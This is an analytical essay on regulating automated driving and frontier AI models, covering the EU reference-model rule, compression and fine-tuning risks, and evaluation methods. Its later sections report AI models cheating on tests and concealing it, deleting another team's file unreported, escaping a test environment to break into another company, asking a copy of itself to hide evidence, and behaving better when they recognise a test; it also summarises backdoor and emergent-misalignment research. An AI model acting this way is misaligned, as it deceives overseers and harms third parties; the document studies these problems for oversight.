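Neither set of rules for automated driving covers Tesla's supervised software, because the driver remains responsible. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the software on April 10, 2026, under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The Finnish agency Traficom explains that the approval began an exemption procedure for technology that doesn't fit existing requirements. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as it would be if it met them.

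RDW says it examined the system for more than 18 months on its test track and on public roads. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over. Sensors check whether they are watching the road. The system warns inattentive drivers and eventually stops them from using it for a time. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says RDW also used data from driving in Europe, data it collected itself, and data from recent Teslas without the system.

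The comparison with other Teslas is closer to Waymo's crash statistics than to a driver model. It could show whether drivers are safer with the system than without it, provided the two groups drive on similar roads. It can't show how well the software would drive alone, but the approval doesn't allow that use.

RDW concluded that the system improves road safety when people use it correctly, but drivers may rely on it too much. In the United States, a congressman asked the federal regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW says that the European and American versions of the software differ and are not comparable. If so, the American safety record, good or bad, is weak evidence about the European system.

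Outsiders can't easily check RDW's conclusion, because Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. RDW's own measurements offer some protection against misleading data, but without the file nobody else can tell how much the decision depended on Tesla's figures.

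Other countries could recognize the Dutch approval or wait. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first to accept it. Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In November, RDW approved a change that lowered the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 100 km/h, the car can now go 110 instead of 150. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, an automated system must obey traffic rules.

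To be approved across the EU, Tesla's FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, needs the votes of 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing 65% of the population. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, and Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 states, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the vote could take place on December 15.

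ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the vote approves Tesla's exemption, EU law requires the European Commission to start adapting the general rules to match. An exemption for one company, debated in private, could therefore become the basis for everyone's requirements.

### Whether authorities can judge the evidence

Regulation 157 requires authorities to do more than run a driver model. The manufacturer must document why the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the authority tests that argument through "targeted spot checks". Some confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, where inspectors can examine it. An authority with few machine learning specialists may not know which parts to check.

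RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, many of them for components. It spent a year and a half on Tesla's system, which still has a human driver to catch mistakes. A safety case for a driverless car will probably take at least as much work, and most countries have less experience with such systems than the Netherlands.

Mutual recognition reduces work because one authority can investigate thoroughly and the others can rely on it. But an error by that authority spreads to every country that accepts its approval. Countries can also face pressure to decide quickly. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* describes emails showing that a Tesla manager lobbied Swedish officials four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators had reviewed any documentation.

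In-service monitoring can catch some of the faults the authority misses, but only after the cars are on the road. If 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year and a fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, there will be about five such crashes in the first year. Authorities could rely less on the manufacturer's argument by keeping improved driver models as a fixed minimum within the safety case. The models would still cover only a few situations, but in those situations a small authority could check the result itself.

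## Frontier AI models judged by comparison with an earlier model

Nobody has verified a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Verification requires a specification, and nobody has written down what a system that answers any question and operates a computer should do in every case. The closest thing a developer has to a reference system is an older model that has gone through a safety assessment. The European Union lets developers use such a model to reduce the outside scrutiny of a new one.

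### The European rule on reference models

The rule is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code, and AI companies can sign it to help show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs warned that this threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Expert evaluators are scarce, and starting from scratch on a model that can do nothing new would waste their time.

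Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose of such comparisons using three Anthropic models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it can put most of its assessment effort into Opus. In the Code's terms, Opus is then a "safe reference model" and the other two are "similarly safe or safer" models.

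The comparison covers one risk at a time. Every company that signs must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model might therefore qualify on weapons of mass destruction but not on cyberattacks. The examples below concern a hypothetical company with an assessed model, Large, and a new model, Small.

| Applies to | Condition | Example |
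|---|---|---|
| Reference | It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the regulator has the report | The regulator has Large's report |
| Reference | The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards | The company built Large, so the Code assumes this |
| Reference | No other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable | Nobody has used Large in a serious attack |
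| New model | No reasonably foreseeable risk scenario that is materially different | Small does the same office work as Large |
| New model | Scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error | Small gets 55% on a biology test and Large gets 60% |
| New model | No known difference likely to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to expect an increase | Small has the same filters as Large |

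A company can also use another developer's model as the reference if it knows enough about that model. Under the Code, a company is assumed to know enough if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A company with less information must show that it knows enough, and must allow for the uncertainty in its comparison.

The first condition has a large gap, because a model on sale before July 2025 can be a reference without ever having had the full assessment. Like the FDA's test of substantial equivalence, the rule relies on an earlier judgment, but here there may not be one. The gap matters mainly for smaller models, because a new frontier model would score far higher than anything from early 2025 and so wouldn't meet the benchmark condition.

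### What a developer may skip

For a model that qualifies, the company doesn't have to:

- bring in independent evaluators to test it for that risk;
- give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards;
- publish a summary of its safety report;
- update that report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.

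The company still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to justify its use of the rule in writing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

So the rule mostly removes outside checks and leaves the company's own. I would have expected roughly the reverse, since the new model qualifies if there are no *known* dangerous differences, and outside evaluators are well placed to find the unknown ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025) says the exemption covers a model "already proven comparably safe", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is, because the Code doesn't require a proof.

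The benchmark condition also depends on how a company reads "negligible". Suppose Large gets 60% on a biology test with 200 questions and Small gets 62%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are compatible with Small being better by nearly 12 percentage points. The Code tells companies to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. On a fair reading, a test this short should therefore count against the company, and the company should have to run a longer one.

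Small differences could add up across a series of models, much as they can in a chain of medical devices. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a recent reference model to have completed the full assessment, but it doesn't expressly address whether a model that used the exemptions counts as having completed it. The AI Office could resolve this by requiring every comparison to be with a model that outsiders have tested.

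The web edition requires benchmarks for both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk, while the European Commission's July 2025 document specifies only "relevant" ones. But the July document explicitly lists a model's architecture and affordances (such as access to tools) among the differences to consider. Affordances matter because a small model that can log in to a company's servers may be more dangerous than a larger one that can't, even if it scores lower on tests.

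### Use and criticism since 2025

It's hard to tell how often companies use the rule, because they send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model. No company appears to have announced relying on it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe models, so at least some people expected companies to need such a section.

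The idea of exempting companies from external assessment was contentious during the drafting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, welcomed changes in a March 2025 draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that the AI Office is nevertheless enforcing definitions of safety that partly come from the companies. This broader criticism applies well to reference models, because the company chooses the benchmarks and the margin and decides which differences are material.

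Outsiders also can't easily compare different companies' choices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ between companies. This matters less within one company, which can give both of its models the same test, but it is a problem for the AI Office if one company calls a two-point increase negligible and another treats it as a reason for a new assessment.

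### What compression and fine-tuning can change

Several experiments show that a model derived from a safe one may become unsafe even if its test scores do not rise, so the rule may not work well.

Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized language models that had undergone "unlearning", extra training meant to make them forget particular news articles and books. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the material before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

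Unlearning of this kind changes the weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization then rounds to the nearest 0.1, the result is 0.5, the same as it would have been without unlearning. The rounding erases the change, and the forgotten material comes back.

A general capability test would probably miss this, because it has no questions about the forgotten material. Quantization also tends to lower general scores a little, and under the European rule a lower score counts in a model's favor. The articles and books were not dangerous, but developers can use similar methods to remove knowledge about weapons. A test of weapons knowledge would then reveal the problem, provided the developer ran it on the compressed model and not just the original.

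A model's score can stay the same even when its answers change. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that compressed models had nearly the same accuracy as the originals but got different questions right.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

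The researchers picked questions that brought out the effect, so 20% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But the controls make the result hard to dismiss. Training on the same kind of code didn't produce hostile answers when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning don't test what a model would do with power, so they are poorly suited to detecting this change. A developer who knew about the insecure code could now foresee the risk and would have to treat the code as a relevant difference, but one who had collected buggy code by accident might not know there was a difference to report.

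Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. That model often gave hostile answers when the marker was present but hardly ever without it. Someone who compared it with the original model on thousands of ordinary prompts would have concluded that the two behaved alike.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually to make a smaller or cheaper model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that the student can also learn things those outputs do not contain.

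They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers. Copies trained on lists from a model without the instruction didn't develop the preference.

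The same thing happened with hostility, a more worrying trait. The researchers took a GPT-4.1 model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

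Cloud and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the effect. Suppose that the student and teacher start with the same weights, and a small amount of training then moves the teacher's weights by δ. On some input, the teacher's output changes by approximately Jδ, where J describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes a small step to match the teacher on that input, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

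δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

A toy model has two weights, a and b. The number it outputs depends on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 0.03 and b by 0.01, so its number rises by 0.04. Training a student to match this number raises both weights equally, because both affect the number equally. The increase in a also raises the student's preference for owls, even though the training example was only a number.

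The proof requires the models to share a starting point. Consistent with this, the trait mostly failed to pass between models with different starting weights in the experiments. This is a problem for the European rule, because when a company derives several models from one base model, they share a starting point.

A well-behaved teacher may pass on good traits in the same way. The danger is greatest when the teacher and the safe reference model are different. A company could compare Small with Large, find that Small scores lower and see nothing suspicious in the training data, yet overlook that the data came from an internal model with a serious fault. The AI Office should therefore ask which models generated the training data and what is known about their behavior.

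Distillation can also make a model safer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with small models trained to suppress a skill, such as multiplication. A little fine-tuning brings a skill suppressed this way back. They then trained a randomly initialized student to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The student behaved much like its teacher but relearned the skill much more slowly. Two models that give similar answers can therefore behave very differently after further training, which matters a lot if the weights are available for download.

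### Why a bound on the outputs would prove little

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and continues. Engineers can measure these probabilities precisely, and could try to prove that the old and new models' probabilities never differ by more than ε. Nobody can compute such a proof over all inputs for a model of this size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, whereas the collision-avoidance table had 120 million states.

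Suppose someone managed it anyway, and showed that the two models would pick a different token at most once in 1,000 steps. For an answer of N tokens, the chance that they diverge somewhere is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. A model working as an agent can easily write 10,000 tokens while editing files and running programs. Once the two models pick different tokens, they are working from different text, and one may delete a file that the other would have kept.

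This resembles the way a controller's errors build up in a closed loop, except that there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two behaviors are. The earlier formula relied on a distance that engineers could measure, such as the gap between two aircraft or two reactor temperatures, so they could work out whether the gap would grow.

Consider three pieces of advice about a medicine:

- "Take these pills with food."
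- "Take these pills without food."
- "Have something to eat when you swallow the tablets."

The first two answers have nearly identical wording but give opposite advice, while the third shares almost no words with the first but means the same thing. A measure based on words would wrongly rate the second answer as closer to the first than the third is. Developers can ask another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the measurement then depends on a second model that nobody has verified either.

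A good measure of similarity would also have to depend on its purpose. In medical advice, a missing "not" could be fatal. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, two programs that look different may be equally dangerous if both break into the same server. A model that refuses a request politely is close to one that refuses rudely, unless the purpose is to measure how models treat users.

A small ε also allows rare disasters. If the old model would never take a certain harmful action, a bound of 0.001 still lets the new one take it 1,000 times in a million opportunities.

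### Finding what got worse

Comparison is much more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. A developer can give the old and new models the same prompts and look at every case where one behaves acceptably and the other doesn't.

Suppose the earlier and new models each refuse 980 of 1,000 requests for help with a crime. If the new model fails on a different 20 requests, it has 20 new faults that comparing the averages would miss. A developer who reads these failures may find a pattern, such as requests in a particular language, and can then rerun the same prompts on versions saved during training to find when the fault appeared.

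The value of a clean result depends on the number and variety of prompts. If a new fault affects one in 1,000 requests of some kind, about 3,000 independent requests of that kind give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault needs a secret marker, or appears only after hours of work as an agent, 3,000 short questions won't help.

Comparing a model with an earlier one works best after compression, because the developer isn't trying to change what the model does. Any consistent difference is worth investigating, as it is when engineers convert a trained network for an aircraft's computer. After fine-tuning, many differences are deliberate, and someone has to decide which are improvements.

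These tests take so little work that the exemption from outside evaluation could be narrower. The AI Office could let a company skip the full external assessment of Small but still require an outside team to spend a few days running paired tests against Large, with prompts the company hasn't seen. Evaluators would save most of the effort Campos wanted to save, and the claim of no known differences would be more credible if someone other than the company had looked for them.

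## Frontier AI models judged on their own behaviour

A frontier model that can do more than any assessed model can't qualify under the European Code's reference-model rule, so its developer has to show what the new model itself does. Evaluators look at what the model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A model that could write working malware but always refuses has the capability without the propensity.

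### What the rules require

Under the EU Code, a company tests its model for each of the four risks, and outside evaluators usually test it too. The company decides beforehand what results would be acceptable, and it may not release a model that doesn't meet that standard. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall the model if it disagrees with the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But the law sets no minimum result for any test, so a developer can comply by following an undemanding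 framework.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now follows the same pattern, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill that depended most directly on the model.

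The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

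| Regime | Evidence about the model | Documented process | Who decides if the results are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Tests for each risk | Safety framework and a report on each model | The company, subject to the Commission's powers |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A summary of the company's own assessment | Published framework and incident reports | The company |
| Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Tests in a federal program | Documents and data on request | Unsettled, because the bill sets no pass mark |
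| Company safety policies | Tests against the company's own thresholds | Whatever the company commits to | The company |

Even people who see the private evidence can find a company's thresholds hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

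US officials may not need a new statute to review AI safeguards. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary, a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of Anthropic's cybersecurity filters in the negotiation that ended a 19-day suspension in mid-2026. If that account is right, this is the nearest American equivalent to an aviation authority approving part of a product.

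### How evaluators measure behavior

The time horizon is a common measure of capability. Evaluators give the model software tasks, record how long each takes a skilled person, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated the runs in which the model cheated.

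| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust, so its evaluation of the model's own behavior relied on comparisons with other models. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

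Cheating is also worth measuring for its own sake. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

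A gap that large is informative, but the low figure needs to be broken down by scenario. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a company whose work resembled that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each of the 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a prompt against cheating made four of the models cheat more. Developers who report a cheating rate should therefore also report the prompt they used.

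### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. The FAA also wants to focus on the finished network, but a cruise-altitude adviser does nothing until someone installs it, while a frontier model can do harm when its developer is still training or testing it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught this, because the behavior arose much earlier.

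Anthropic has since given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk teams. One early result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

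Nobody could have made that estimate by testing a released model, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing.

The terms Anthropic announced in October are narrower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can't veto findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories. Anthropic still decides what belongs in those categories.

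OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models and many records of earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version, including any findings about internal models that are withheld from the public.

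Apollo's project is larger, with six people working for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls and whether anyone would detect such behavior. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't use what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

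An aviation authority often publishes less than any of these evaluators, because it keeps manufacturers' technical data confidential. This does little to weaken its oversight, since it can demand the data it needs and the aircraft can't enter service until it is satisfied. An evaluator that can't stop a release can only persuade people, so redactions weaken its influence much more.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they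 assess. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't address friendships or who can end the arrangement.

Aviation regulators aren't perfectly independent either. The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' own employees, who work under its supervision. The difference is that the law, and not the manufacturer, gives the FAA its budget and its powers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no settled funding system and no standards for access or reporting. I'd expect

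 public funding and a legal right of access to matter more than any further refinement of the redaction terms.

### Uses without a boundary

Engineers could test the collision-avoidance networks against all 120 million states in the table, but nobody can list the situations a general-purpose model will face, because users can ask it about anything, connect it to new tools, and leave it to work for days.

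*Bounding the Black Box* cites a study in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time when only the formatting changed. Testers who tried only one version of each request could easily have approved an unsafe model.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that a weaker model with better software could outperform a stronger one. Evaluators who test only the model may therefore learn little about the agent that a customer builds from it next year. An aircraft manufacturer that moved a certified network into a different system would have to repeat part of the approval.

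Some users also search for failures on purpose, which an intruding aircraft doesn't do. Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons requests. If 100 attempts were independent, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. The developer can ban a user who keeps trying, so the risk also depends on how well the developer monitors accounts.

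A developer can narrow what a model is used for. A bank, for example, could limit an assistant to looking up balances and block every other action with ordinary code. This would give the assistant something close to an operational design domain, but would also remove most of what makes a frontier model valuable.

### Models that recognize a test

A collision-avoidance network receives the same few numbers in a simulation as in flight, so it cannot tell the two apart. A language model receives much more context, and details such as an invented company with one employee or a password left conveniently in plain sight can reveal that it is being tested.

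Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real cases, recognizes a fraction r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. Testers will then see misbehavior in only (1 − r)p of their tests. If they run n tests and see none, the 3/n rule gives

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r)),

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model never recognizes a test and 1% if it recognizes 90% of them. If it recognizes all of them, the tests put no limit on p, however many there are. The testers usually don't know r, which makes this worse than an ordinary shortage of data.

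Needham, Edkins and colleagues tried to measure this recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Much stronger models have appeared since.

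Recognising a test affects how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

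In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed the model reasoning substantially about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR that the model had misbehaved during internal use, including one incident in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misconduct. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

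A good score is ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could mean that OpenAI trained it to work honestly, or that the model is better at detecting when it is being checked. Evaluators can narrow this down by reading the model's reasoning, replaying real tasks as tests, and looking for misconduct in records of ordinary use. Most of this requires access to the company's systems, which is the best argument for embedding evaluators there.

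Asking a frontier model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked.

### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, argues that regulators should set a numerical limit on a system's failure rate instead of accepting vague assurances. A public authority would first choose the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then show statistically that the failure rate is below δ. An accountable body would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and anyone could repeat the test after an update without seeing the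 model's weights.

The first tool, RoMA, could test, for example, a camera network that detects pedestrians. It makes many randomly altered copies of one picture and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. If 1,000 copies had an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.50 counted as a failure, the failure threshold would be six standard deviations above the average. A normally distributed score would exceed that threshold about once in a billion times.

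A claim about one-in-a-billion events based on 1,000 samples depends almost entirely on the normality assumption. If one disturbance in 100,000 puts glare exactly over the pedestrian and makes the network fail, the real failure rate would be 10,000 times the calculated one, and there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 copies would include that disturbance.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates from many pictures and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error from having sampled only some of them. For a margin of t and 99% confidence, it needs

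n = ln(100) / (2t²)

pictures. A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000. Levy and Perl suggest a target of δ = 10⁻⁹, and the margin can't be larger than the target, so n would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million pictures a second, that would take roughly 73,000 years, before counting the disturbed copies of each picture. Simply running independent tests and seeing no failures would need about 4.6 billion for the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for very rare failures.

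The target is also a rate per hour, while the tools calculate a rate per picture. At ten pictures a second, the permitted rate per picture would be about 36,000 times smaller than the hourly target, unless the braking system can tolerate isolated mistakes.

The method has a more basic gap because it starts only from pictures the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians in clear, undisturbed pictures, those pictures never enter the calculation. A regulator would need a separate limit on such errors.

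*Bounding the Black Box* presents the braking system as a proof of concept and gives no results from a real one. The evidence for RoMA comes from small networks, including ACAS Xu ones, where its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is useful for a failure rate of 10%, but not for one in a billion. On language models with random typing errors, the scores often weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. In one exhaustive check the estimate was still close (94.44% against a true 94.61%), but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. The method also assumes random disturbances, whereas someone trying to misuse a chatbot chooses the words carefully.

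### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much stronger kind of evidence. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier proves either that the system satisfies the specification in that world model or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

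Julian and Kochenderfer's work on collision avoidance already has this structure, with equations of motion as the world model, "no near mid-air collision" as the specification, and a reachability tool as the verifier. Even with only two aircraft in the world model, the HorizontalCAS proof failed when turns were slightly less exact.

A frontier model affects people, who are much harder to describe in equations. A proof that a chatbot's biology answers never contribute to an attack would need a world model that predicts what readers do with them. Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for a proof to establish much about the physical world.

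Dalrymple and colleagues address part of this in their definition. The world model doesn't have to be complete, because engineers can deliberately design it to overestimate what might happen. To prove that an agent never leaks a password, for example, an engineer could assume that an attacker reads everything the agent sends over the network. The engineer then has to prove only that nothing the agent sends depends on the password, and doesn't need a theory of how attackers behave.

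Assuming the worst about every user works well for passwords. In biology, it would mean treating every reader as malicious and highly skilled, and a chatbot could pass only by refusing nearly every question. The cautious model makes the proof possible by ruling out most useful behavior.

The world model can also be wrong. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models, or a probability distribution over them, which helps if one of them is right. Someone still has to compare them with measurements, as cardiologists had to check the blood-flow simulation with a pressure wire.

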